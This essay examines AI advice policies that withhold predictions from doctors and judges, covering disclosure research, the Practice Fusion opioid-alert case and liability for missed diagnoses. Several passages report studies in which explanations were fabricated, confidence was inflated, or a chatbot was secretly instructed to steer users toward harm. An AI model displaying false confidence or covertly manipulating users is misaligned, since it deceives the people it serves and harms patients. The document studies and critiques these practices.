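In the fact-checking experiment, letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about improved accuracy more than any change to what people saw. It raised accuracy by 2.6 points over showing people all of the AI's advice. When the AI decided those cases, also showing people its estimates in the others added only 0.2 points.

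Letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about takes more authority from people than withholding its advice does. A doctor who gets no advice still examines the patient and makes the diagnosis, but if the AI decides, she may never see the case. The label "confident" can also mislead. The fact-checking policy let the AI decide statements even when its confidence was just above 69%, and it would get about 31% of those wrong. People would do no better on average, but nobody would be in a position to notice an individual mistake.

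A court or hospital may have reasons to have a human decide every case even if accuracy suffers. Automation at least makes it clear that the software decides, whereas a policy of withholding advice can shape a judge's ruling while the judge appears to have made it alone. If the law or the deployer rules out automation, the relevant comparison is between showing all the advice and other ways of informing the person who decides.

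### A trial for one workplace

A hospital could answer this question for its own doctors by comparing the advice policy it wants to use with showing all the advice. It should also test a simpler display and a version of the policy with a button that reveals withheld advice, since either might achieve most of the benefit with less interference. Each doctor could use every arrangement in random order, for several weeks each, because doctors need time to learn what an empty panel means. If the hospital plans to explain the policy to doctors when it introduces the system, it should also explain it to the doctors in the trial.

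The hospital would need to check diagnoses against biopsies or later test results where it can, and count missed diseases separately from false alarms. It would also need about 6,000 cases under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 82% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. It would probably need more than that, because each doctor handles many of the cases.

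A small trial that finds no significant difference does not show that showing all the advice is just as good as withholding some. Before the trial starts, the hospital should decide how large a loss of accuracy would justify withholding advice. Suppose it chooses 1 point. If the results are consistent with showing everything being anywhere from 3 points worse to 1 point better, the hospital still can't tell whether withholding is justified. If the results rule out a loss of more than 1 point, it should show its doctors all the advice.

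## Do people notice the steering, and does telling them change it?

If a hospital explains its advice policy to doctors, as in the trial just described, the policy may work better or worse. Doctors who get no explanation probably won't notice how the system is influencing them.

### Explanations built to produce a decision

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin showed that people can be strongly influenced without noticing. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a text was biased or toxic. An AI recommended an answer and explained it with scores that were supposed to show how much each feature of the case had counted for or against that answer.

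The researchers used 272 people's responses to train a model that predicted what someone would decide after seeing a given recommendation and explanation. They then searched for the explanation scores most likely to lead people to a decision the researchers had chosen. They kept the recommendation the same and required the scores to add up in its favor. But the search started from random numbers and did not use the AI that had made the recommendation, so the explanation gave no information about how that AI had reached its answer.

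Almost 1,200 people then made decisions with either standard explanations or altered ones. When the aim was benign, the researchers steered people toward the answer that best combined human and AI judgment. Accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks, but not in the toxicity task, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. The researchers also tested a hostile aim by steering people toward biased answers, such as predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Decisions became significantly less fair on at least one of two measures in three tasks, and there was weaker evidence of the same effect in the toxicity task.

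Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as the standard ones, whether the aim was benign or hostile. Each person saw only one kind of explanation and was asked how good it was, not whether anything seemed wrong, so some may have had suspicions they never reported. But a hospital can't rely on satisfaction surveys to find out whether a display is helping its doctors or misleading them.

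### When the system overstates its confidence

An inflated confidence figure is a false statement about the AI, as the invented scores were. Vodrahalli and colleagues used a formula to raise the displayed confidence, and one of its settings would make an AI that was barely better than a coin toss appear at least 73% sure. The method improved decisions in the United States and then among new participants in the United Kingdom. On two image tasks, the UK participants were about 5 percentage points more accurate than people who saw the original confidence.

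Unlike a policy that only withholds predictions, this method gives a doctor numbers that are not the AI's real estimates. If the AI displays 80% confidence but is right in only 65 of 100 such cases, the display is false even when it leads her to the correct diagnosis. She may use the number in ways the designers did not plan for, such as deciding whether a risky operation is worthwhile or telling a patient how certain the result is.

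The benefit could also fade once doctors learn about the inflation. Suppose most doctors subtract 15 points from the confidence the AI displays. The system therefore shows 80% when its real confidence is 65%, and they act as if it were 65% sure. A colleague who takes the display at face value is 15 points too confident. If the hospital reveals the inflation and the other doctors subtract another 15 points, they will act as if the AI were only 50% sure. To restore the effect, the system would have to display 95%, which leaves little room for further increases. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study how people adapt over time.

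Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when people learn that an AI is overconfident. Participants guessed which of three US cities a photograph showed, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. In one group, the AI's displayed confidence averaged 80%, and only 26% of participants recognized that it was overconfident. In a second experiment, the researchers told new participants about the overconfidence and gave them feedback on ten practice tasks, and 74% recognized it.

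Knowing about the AI's false confidence did not make people significantly more accurate. They misused wrong advice less often (32%, down from 41%) but failed to use correct advice more often (80%, up from 73%). They also trusted the AI's answers less, although the answers were just as accurate as before. People seem to have taken the false confidence as a sign that the AI was generally unreliable, when they only needed to discount the confidence number.

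In this study, even before anyone revealed the overconfidence, the overconfident display raised accuracy over people's first answers by only 7 points, compared with 12 points for an honest display. This result probably differs from Vodrahalli and colleagues' because of the quality of the advice. Their AI was right 78% to 90% of the time, and the gains were largest where it was most accurate. Pushing people to follow advice more often helps if the advice is much better than their own judgment, but Li and colleagues' AI was only about 5 points more accurate than people working alone.

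### Clinicians who know that the AI has withheld something

A hospital that withholds an AI's predictions can tell clinicians so with a notice where the predictions would have appeared. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested such a notice on 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read cases based on real patients admitted with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. Each condition had its own standard treatment, and an AI scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100.

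Each clinician first treated three patients without the AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either every score or the words "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. They used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, and only about 10% of those scores were right. No hospital could choose this well, but this method let the researchers study how clinicians react to the notice separately from how well a system selects. The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI's score was marked for withholding.

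| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated a condition the patient did not have | Failed to treat a condition the patient had |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's mostly wrong scores | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A notice in place of those scores | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Seeing the wrong scores lowered accuracy by 12 points, and replacing them with a notice recovered 5 of those points. The remaining 7-point gap could be due to chance, but the rise in untreated conditions from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. The notice prevented the extra unnecessary treatment that the wrong scores had caused, but patients missed needed treatment as often as when clinicians saw those scores. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the worse error, because delaying antibiotics can harm patients with severe infections.

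Everyone worked without the AI first, so tiredness or practice may explain part of the difference between aided and unaided work. The clinicians were also answering an online survey that took about 20 minutes, with no real patients at risk.

The result still shows a weakness in how designers estimate the value of showing advice. They often measure r0(x), the expected error without advice, on people who have no AI at all. A clinician who reads a notice knows that the AI has withheld something, so her expected error, rn(x), may differ. In this experiment r0 was 38%, r1 was 50% and rn was 45%. A designer using data from unaided clinicians would have predicted a 12-point reduction in error from withholding the scores, but the actual reduction was 5 points.

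When the error rates with and without advice are closer, the difference could reverse the decision. The clinician in the earlier example is wrong in 20% of cases on her own and 24% with advice, so the policy withholds the advice. If a notice raised her unaided error rate to 25%, she would do better with the advice. A hospital can avoid wrongly withholding advice by estimating rn(x) directly from cases in which the working system left the panel empty at random.

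### How silence becomes a signal

People are used to devices that stay silent when nothing is wrong. Suppose 40% of a group of patients have pneumonia, and a doctor assumes that the AI works like a smoke alarm, showing a score for 60% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it. Silence would then lower the chance of pneumonia from 40% to 25%, and she may reasonably decide not to prescribe antibiotics. But if the system withholds scores equally often for both groups, the chance is still 40%, and she has left some patients untreated because she took silence as evidence against pneumonia.

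Jabbour and colleagues suggest that their clinicians may have made this inference, much as jurors draw their own conclusions about topics that a trial leaves out. They also suggest that the scores still on the screen drew attention away from the missing ones. A doctor who sees a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia may think more about heart failure. This could explain why an earlier experiment by Bondi and colleagues, in which the AI showed either all of its output or none, found no similar problem.

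The researchers had tried to prevent the misunderstanding. Before seeing any notices, clinicians had to select the statement that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". They could not continue until they chose it, so choosing it did not prove that they understood it or would remember it while treating a patient. A better test would ask doctors how likely pneumonia is when its score is missing and compare their answers with the true figure. The notice could also state that figure, so doctors would have less to guess.

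Experience with decision-support tools may help. Among clinicians who had never used one in practice, the notice raised the rate of untreated conditions by 13 points over unaided work, compared with 2 points among those who had. The researchers did not test this difference for statistical significance, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. If experience is the reason, a short trial would make an open policy look worse than it would be after a few months.

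### Exposing a harmful aim

Disclosure works much better when the influence is one that people would want to resist. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on everyday topics. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to steer them toward something harmful, such as taking high risks with their money. About half used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then labeled each manipulative reply, and users could open the reply to see the exact words, the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

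Participants rated how true a relevant statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Without DISARM, their beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points in the direction the chatbot was pushing. With it, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. People with DISARM also rated the chatbot's intentions lower, at 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0 in the other group. They were less inclined to act on its advice, but this effect was smaller.

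Most of them did not confront the chatbot. About 40% of their messages simply continued the conversation, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. They questioned its statements about six times as often as its motives. People can apparently discount advice privately while staying polite, so if a hospital's doctors don't complain, that doesn't mean they have ignored a disclosure.

The labels were reliable because they came from the chatbot's own plan, which recorded its tactic and aim before each reply. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect manipulation from the text alone, their classifier hardly agreed with human readers. A hospital can check its own advice policy more easily, since the system can record why it withheld each prediction. But an outsider who suspected the hospital of hiding a bad policy would not have those records.

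The experiment also lacked a group that saw similar warnings about an honest chatbot, so its results cannot show whether DISARM helped people recognize bad advice or just made them suspicious of all advice. Each person had only one conversation, and the study did not test which parts of the interface caused its effect.

### What happens when people learn about a nudge

Most research on disclosing well-meant influence concerns nudges. In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) combined 117 comparisons from 23 publications, covering almost 16,000 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behavior slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations, but this advantage disappeared when they looked only at studies that also had a group with no nudge. They found no sign that disclosure generally weakens nudges.

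This is only modest reassurance for a hospital. About 88% of the comparisons concerned defaults, where one option applies unless the person chooses another, and only two took place in real-world settings. A default can keep working after disclosure because accepting it is still the easiest thing to do. Withholding a prediction can also keep working, since a doctor who knows about the policy still can't see the prediction. But she has to guess which option an empty panel favors, which she wouldn't have to do with a default.

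Participants may also not have understood the disclosures. Michaelsen (2024) reports in *Transparency and nudging* that in several studies, about half of participants or fewer could correctly answer simple questions about the disclosure they had received. In two experiments, about a third of people noticed a preselected option on their own, and only about 60% noticed it when a message pointed it out. A disclosure that people don't understand is unlikely to change what they do, so these studies provide little evidence about doctors who fully understand a policy.

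Michaelsen also describes exceptions in which disclosure weakened a nudge. In one study, it led people to choose fewer luxury features in an apartment, but not fewer environmentally friendly ones. In another, it weakened a nudge toward a riskier lottery. Disclosure also reduced the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%. The first two results would fit the idea that people mainly resist influences they dislike, but the charity result fits less well, because many of the participants presumably approved of the cause.

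Trust seems to depend on when people learn about a nudge. In some studies, people thought worse of a nudge's designer when they learned about it afterward, while other studies found no such effect when people knew from the start. So if a hospital expects doctors to find out about its policy eventually, it has a practical reason to tell them up front, as well as the moral reason that their consent matters.

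### Losing harmful influence without losing useful help

A good disclosure would make people resist a harmful policy and still benefit from a helpful one. Suppose one policy raises doctors' accuracy by 4 points and another, designed to sell more treatments, lowers it by 4. If disclosure cut the influence of both by 78%, the benefit and the harm would each shrink to about 0.9 points. Disclosure would then be worthwhile only if harmful policies did more damage overall than helpful ones did good. If doctors could tell the two apart, disclosure could remove the harm and keep most of the benefit.

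None of these experiments tested that directly. Smith and colleagues studied only harmful aims, and Jabbour and colleagues studied only a helpful one. An experiment could randomly assign doctors to receive advice from a policy that aims at accuracy or one that aims at more treatment, using recorded cases so that no patient is at risk. Half of each group would get a full explanation of their policy, including its goal. The experiment would test whether the explanation reduces the influence of the policy aimed at more treatment more than that of the policy aimed at accuracy.

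In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the notice appeared where the AI was usually wrong. Doctors might react differently if told that the AI is confident but has withheld its answer because people tend to misuse it. They could take this as a useful warning about their own habits, or spend their time trying to guess the answer.

A policy that keeps learning is also harder to explain, because the explanation changes the behavior that its reliance model predicts. Suppose doctors overreact to empty panels once they understand the policy. Withholding advice will then help less often, and if the system retrains on their new decisions, it will show advice more often. Doctors who remember the original explanation will then misread an empty panel, because it no longer means what the hospital told them.

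## Whose goal should the policy serve?

When a hospital explains an advice policy to its doctors, it has to say what the policy is for. The same reliance model could be used to improve diagnoses, save the hospital money or sell drugs. At least five parties might want to set the goal. The decision-maker wants to be right, but she may also want to finish on time and avoid lawsuits. The affected person wants a good result by his own standards. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* notes that most treatment algorithms aim for the longest life, while a patient may prefer the least painful treatment. The deployer has a budget to keep to. The vendor, the company that makes the software, wants to keep its customers and may also take money from drug companies. The public pays for much of the care and, where the policy advises judges, lives alongside the defendants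 they release.

### The price of a missed case

These parties can disagree about when to show advice even if they all want accurate diagnoses. Suppose 200 of every thousand patients have a disease, and the reliance model makes these predictions:

| Per 1,000 patients | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 60 | 40 |
| False alarms | 80 | 140 |
| Total cost if both errors cost the same | 140 | 180 |
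| Total cost if a missed case costs five times as much | 380 | 340 |

The advice prevents 20 missed cases and causes 60 false alarms, so the policy shows it only if a missed case is considered more than three times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital cannot determine from patients' records whether it is. The policy in Noti and Chen's pretrial experiment, which reduced false positives but increased false negatives, in effect weighted the two errors equally.

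The ratio can also reverse the direction in which a policy steers the doctor. If she knows nothing about a patient beyond what the system has on record, and a missed case costs c times as much as a false alarm, the earlier formula for the value of showing becomes

V = ((c + 1)p − 1)(a1 − a0)

Here p is the probability of disease, a0 is her chance of diagnosing it without the advice, and a1 is her chance with the advice. If a missed disease counts five times as much as a false diagnosis, the policy steers her toward diagnosing disease when p is above one sixth, or about 17%. If the two errors count equally, the threshold is 50%. When p is 30%, the equal-weight policy shows only advice that makes her less likely to diagnose disease, and the five-to-one policy shows only advice that makes her more likely to.

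*Fairness in machine learning (2020)* calls such thresholds value-laden. A court that lowers its threshold for detaining defendants protects the public, but it also jails more people who would have kept to the terms of their release.

### Practice Fusion

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records and earned money partly from drug companies, which paid it to put alerts in the software. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations and admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The civil settlement also covered thirteen other sponsored alert programs, but the claims about those remain allegations. The opioid maker, Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty in November 2020 and admitted that one purpose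 of the alert it had sponsored was to increase sales, according to the department's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, describes the alerts doctors saw. One prompted them to record a pain score. A second suggested a longer questionnaire if the patient had chronic pain or had reported a score of at least 4 out of 10 twice in three months. A third told them to make a follow-up plan and offered an alphabetical menu of nine options. "Opioid Therapy" came after physical therapy and ordinary painkillers, with long-acting, extended-release opioids in parentheses.

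Purdue's marketing staff largely set the goal. In early talks, the companies discussed a tool to screen patients for risk of opioid abuse, but they dropped it. Practice Fusion estimated that the alerts would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. A Practice Fusion employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to Purdue directly. Purdue paid nearly $1 million, and its marketers asked for extended-release opioids to appear as a treatment option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain, approved the change. Another employee noted that Purdue kept citing "Rx lift", meaning more prescriptions, as the main objective.

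Each alert could look like ordinary help. Doctors are supposed to ask about pain, and a federal quality measure called for a follow-up plan. The menu named no brand and listed only real treatments, but it presented them as equals. Federal guidelines published less than four months before the launch recommended other treatments over opioids for chronic pain, and immediate-release opioids first if a patient did need them. Staff at both companies had read the guidelines and left these recommendations out.

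Doctors were unlikely to discover the goal from what they saw on the screen. The Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) reports that a dermatologist who had used the software for five years did not recall seeing that kind of alert, though she may never have received one.

The alerts appeared about 230 million times between July 2016 and spring 2019. Practice Fusion admitted that they led to additional prescriptions, and that doctors who received them prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. That comparison can't show how large the effect was, because doctors with more patients in pain would both see more alerts and prescribe more opioids. The program continued after December 2016, when Practice Fusion showed Purdue that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain afterward,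 the lowest figure among the treatments compared.

### What adaptation would add

Practice Fusion's alerts followed fixed rules about the patient's record, so two doctors with the same patient would have seen the same menu. The contract also called for targeting doctors who prescribed certain painkillers with messages about the program, but targeting a group doesn't require predicting how each doctor will react.

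A reliance model would have made the alerts more effective for Purdue. Suppose an alert leads half of doctors to prescribe the drug to 6 more patients per thousand, while the other half become suspicious and prescribe it to 4 fewer. Showing the alert to everyone adds an average of 1 prescription per thousand patients. Showing it only to the first half adds an average of 3, and the doctors most likely to complain never see it. An accuracy policy uses the same calculation, with correct diagnoses in place of prescriptions.

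Adaptation would also make the scheme harder to detect. Anyone could compare Practice Fusion's menu with the guidelines, but an adaptive system might show each doctor a reasonable selection, with its purpose visible only in the pattern across thousands of selections. An inspector would need to see what the system was rewarded for in training.

Practice Fusion's agreement with prosecutors required an independent organization to approve every sponsored alert before use. That works for a fixed set of alerts, but a policy that keeps learning would need approval of its goal and repeated checks on what it does. Even the simpler arrangement led to a dispute over whether the company had complied. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the company said it had, and paid a further $200,000 in 2022 to resolve the dispute.

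### Weights inside research policies

Advice policies designed by academic researchers, whom nobody paid to favor a drug, also contain goals besides accuracy. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) introduced TeamRules, a system that takes into account the time and effort a person spends on advice she disagrees with. A weight, α, sets how much one such disagreement counts relative to one wrong decision. The system ignores her time and effort when α is 0, and never contradicts her when α is 1, because the disagreement would count as much as the mistake it corrected.

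Suppose α is 0.1, so ten disagreements count as much as one misdiagnosis. The later version of TeamRules then shows contradictory advice only if it lowers the doctor's expected error by more than 10 percentage points. Advice that would lower it from 20% to 12% stays hidden. Over a thousand such patients, hiding the advice spares the doctor a thousand disagreements but results in 80 avoidable misdiagnoses.

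There are good reasons to count the doctor's time. Doctors who face too many contradictions may start ignoring the AI, and time spent on one patient is unavailable to the next. But the two TeamRules papers differ on whose preferences this weight, α, should reflect. In the 2022 paper, it mainly reflects the individual's tolerance for disagreement. In the 2024 paper, Wolczynski and colleagues describe it as a trade-off that belongs to the context or organization. A doctor who sets α herself is partly deciding how much risk her patients should bear for her convenience. A hospital that sets α is deciding how to divide staff time among patients. That is a normal part of running a hospital, but the hospital also has a financial reason to set α high.

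The later paper also gives missed cases and false alarms separate weights. In one simulation, missing heart disease counted three times as much as wrongly diagnosing it. TeamRules persuaded the simulated expert to correct 70% of the missed cases. But so many healthy patients received a wrong diagnosis that total errors rose by 17.6%, which someone who weighted all errors equally would call a failure. Both papers tested TeamRules only on simulated users.

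*When not to help*, by Steyvers and Mayer, describes a policy that withholds help partly so that the user will still listen later. In their model, each piece of unneeded advice makes the user less likely to follow the next. With their standard settings, the first lowers that chance from 100% to 70%, and the second lowers it to 49%. The policy therefore stays silent in familiar situations so that the user is more likely to follow its advice in unfamiliar ones. In a simulation of 100 decisions, users were right 91% of the time with this policy, compared with 85% if the AI always advised and 77% if it never did. The researchers have not yet tested these assumptions on people.

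Silence does no harm in that simulation, because the user never makes a mistake in a familiar situation. In another version, she is wrong in 10% of familiar cases. The best policy still gives advice only about half the time, presumably in the unfamiliar cases, although its advice is always correct. Overall accuracy is 82.5% under this policy, compared with 80.6% under constant advice. If the user were a doctor, the AI would let some patients receive a wrong diagnosis it could have prevented, in order to keep her attention for its advice about others. Steyvers and Mayer also count a correct decision 14 steps later as worth about half as much as one now. That is a reasonable technical choice in a simulation, but in a hospital it would mean valuing later patients less than current ones.

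The model rewards only correct decisions, so keeping the user's attention is a means to that end. A vendor could instead reward attention itself, because customers who use a product tend to renew. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, separates measures of benefit to users from measures of satisfaction and engagement. Optimizing for benefit creates no conflict of interest. Satisfaction is an imperfect guide to benefit, and relying on it becomes disloyal if a company leaves a known flaw uncorrected because fixing it would reduce engagement. Optimizing for engagement to keep customers or make money is a conflict of interest from the start.

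### Who should choose

The policy could serve the decision-maker's own stated goal. If a doctor says that a missed case is five times as bad as a false alarm, the policy uses that ratio and remains her tool. But her decisions may not match what she says. If she treats only patients whose risk is above 33%, she is acting as if a missed case were twice as bad, and the hospital has to decide which ratio to believe. A larger problem is that her ratio may reflect her fear of being sued, while her patients undergo the unnecessary tests. Patients with the same symptoms would also face different risks depending on which doctor they saw.

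The policy could serve the affected person instead. A hospital could ask a patient whether he cares more about avoiding pain or living longer, and adjust the policy to his answer. But when patients can't say what they want, other people have to judge their interests. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* notes that doctors and families disagree about this most sharply when deciding whether to continue life-saving treatment for a child. In bail decisions, the defendant's interest is usually to go free, but a policy that served only him would ignore the people he might hurt.

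A public body could set the standard, much as committees and Congress write the rules of evidence. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court (2014)* shows how a court could apply such a standard. Stakeholders decide how bad each type of error is relative to the other, and the forecasters build that ratio into the forecast. A public standard seems best for courts, where a judge uses public power and defendants should not face different ratios in different courtrooms. It suits medicine less well because patients reasonably want different things. Someone also has to check that software follows the published standard. Practice Fusion's contract cited a federal quality measure and promised to follow national guidelines, but the alerts didn't properly follow either.

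The remaining proposal is a duty of loyalty, like the one a trustee owes to the person whose money she manages. Lange argues that companies take on this duty when they design an assistant to look as if it acts for its users and users come to rely on it. A trustee who puts a client's money into a business she profits from has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because the conflict of interest compromised her judgment. On this view, a vendor that let drug sales influence an advice policy would breach its duty even if a trial showed that diagnoses had improved. The vendor would have to remove the conflict, keep it from affecting the design or stop the activity. Lange suggests separating staff responsible for engagement from those who design what users see, and keeping records that outsiders can review.

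Legal scholars have made similar proposals for AI agents. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents (2025)* describes an agent that helps a user but is disloyal because it doesn't get her the best deal available. *AI Agents and the Law (2025)* warns that a company's secret instructions to its agent could also breach loyalty. *Who Does Your AI Work For? (2026)* says conversational AI currently owes its users no duty of loyalty, and *Governing AI Agents (2025)* calls adapting the legal duties to AI agents "far from straightforward". Lange also cites objections by Khan and Pozen to treating digital platforms as loyal advisers. They argue that the platforms' conflicts of interest are built into their business, that the duty would be hard to enforce on such a scale, and that the reassuring label could displace stronger regulation.

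The main difficulty for an advice policy is deciding who is owed loyalty. Lange's duty is owed to the user, who in a hospital is the doctor, and a system loyal to her might help her avoid lawsuits at her patients' expense. A hospital could require the software to serve her only in her role as the patient's doctor. That would rule out both Purdue's sales target and her wish to avoid lawsuits as goals, but the designers would still have to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one missed case.

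## Who is responsible when the human formally decides?

When a hospital decides how many false alarms it will accept to prevent one missed case, it also accepts that it will miss some cases. If a patient whose case was missed sues, the diagnosis will be recorded under a doctor's name.

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for what she did only if she had enough control over it and knew, or could have found out, what it could lead to. If a nurse injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabeled the vial, she controls the syringe but isn't to blame. She would be to blame if the label were correct and she hadn't read it, because her ignorance would be her own fault.

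An advice policy leaves a doctor formally in control, since she can still order any test and make any diagnosis, but it changes what she knows. Whether she is to blame for not knowing something depends largely on what the hospital told her. If the policy was secret, she had no reason to look for a missing prediction. If the hospital explained the policy and gave her a button that reveals withheld advice, she could have found out, so she bears some of the responsibility. The button also helps the hospital's lawyers, who can easily argue after a missed diagnosis that she should have checked that panel, even though nobody can check every empty panel on a busy shift.

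### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. Their makers cannot predict what they will do after learning from new data, and their users cannot control them, so nobody has both the foresight and the control that responsibility requires. *The proposed EU Directives for AI liability leave worrying gaps* describes a legal version, in which an AI predicts where in the body a patient's cancer began and the doctor has no way to check the prediction. If it is wrong, she has probably not breached her duty, because she could not have known, although the patient could have sued a human pathologist for the same mistake.

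The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that human operators will be blamed for failures they had little control over. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organization behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Doctors seem to expect this. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians about AI that explains its advice. One said of prescribing a drug that "it's still 100% on me".

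Professionals have always made decisions using filtered information, however, and they remain answerable for those decisions. A radiologist works from the images a technician kept and a referral note another doctor shortened, but she is still responsible for her report. She owes the patient an explanation of her reading, whatever the software did.

But being answerable is different from being to blame. When a laboratory forgets to send an abnormal result, people mostly blame the laboratory. The comparison with ordinary filtering therefore suggests that whoever runs the filter is responsible for what it removes. Ordinary filtering also differs from an advice policy, because a technician discards an image for being blurred, not for how a particular radiologist would react to it, and the two can discuss it.

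### A missed tumor

Suppose an AI flags a small spot on a chest X-ray as a possible tumor. The advice policy withholds the flag because its reliance model predicts that the radiologist would send too many patients with such spots for a biopsy. She reads the X-ray without the flag and reports nothing suspicious, and a year later the patient has advanced lung cancer.

Suppose also that the model's predictions are accurate, and that 30 of every thousand patients with this kind of flag have cancer:

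| Per 1,000 flagged patients | Flag withheld | Flag shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 10 | 6 |
| Healthy patients sent for a biopsy | 60 | 200 |

Withholding the flags spares 140 healthy people a biopsy but misses four more cancers. The policy gives a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy equal weight, so it withholds the flags. It would show them only if a missed cancer counted more than 35 times as much as an unnecessary biopsy.

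The missed tumor was therefore not a malfunction. Anyone with these figures could have predicted that about four in every thousand patients would be harmed this way, though not that this patient would be one of them. That closes much of Matthias's responsibility gap, because people are often responsible for risks to strangers they cannot identify. For example, an engineer who sets a bridge's safety margin is responsible for the risk to whoever crosses it.

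The radiologist had the X-ray, so if most competent colleagues would have seen the spot, missing it was her mistake, with or without an AI. Under a federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw (2025), software that marks possible abnormalities directs clinicians' attention and is not meant to replace a qualified radiologist's review. But she didn't know about the flag. If the hospital had told her only that it used an AI to find tumors, she may have taken the empty panel as reassurance and looked less closely.

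The hospital could have known the figures and changed the policy, so it comes closest to meeting both conditions for responsibility for the missing flag. It could have exempted possible cancers, or shown the flag with a note that only 3% of such spots are cancer. If it never asked what the policy would miss, it is to blame for not knowing, like the nurse who didn't read the label.

The vendor knew how the system had performed in testing. If it gave the hospital the figures in the table, the hospital made an informed choice, but if it advertised only "fewer errors", much of the responsibility is the vendor's. A patient may still find it hard to win a case against a software company. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review covering the UK and Ireland, found that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable.

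The policy's designer, perhaps an engineer at the vendor, gave the two errors equal weight and may not have noticed that this was a choice. The designer couldn't have known about this patient, but could have built software that would not run until the hospital entered its own ratio for weighting the errors.

### What the records would show

In court, much would depend on what the system had stored. If it stored only what appeared on the screen, the AI would appear to have found nothing, and the patient would probably sue the radiologist without learning about the flag. If it stored only the AI's findings, the radiologist would appear to have ignored a correct warning. She needs a log of both to defend herself.

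The flag would also make the tumor look easier to find than it was, because the AI's mark around it clearly points it out. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors find it hard to excuse a specialist for missing it.

Even with a complete log, the patient might lose the case against the hospital. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane et al., 2026) explains that patients in the United States and Germany generally have to prove that a breach of duty caused their injury. According to the reliance model, the radiologist would have missed six of the ten cancers even with the flag. The chance that the flag would have made a difference to this patient is therefore only 40%, assuming that a flag never makes the radiologist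 miss a cancer she would otherwise have found. American civil courts usually require more than 50%, though some states compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. So the hospital could use the reliance model, which led to the flag being hidden, as evidence that hiding it probably did no harm.

### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a randomized study that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in the journal NEJM AI. More than 1,300 members of the public judged imaginary lawsuits against radiologists who had missed an abnormality. These are the results for a missed brain bleed:

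| What participants read about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| There was no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist's defense suffered more when the AI had found the bleed than it benefited when the AI had missed it. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that AI makes errors.

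The same team then tested whether the order of work matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants judged a case in which a radiologist rejected an AI's correct finding of a bleed. Of those told that she had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% of those told that she had first read it without the AI and then again with the result. The study did not explore the reasons, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Perhaps the first reading convinced participants that she had made up her own mind. If so, Noti and Chen's practice of asking for a person's estimate before showing advice might also protect doctors in court.

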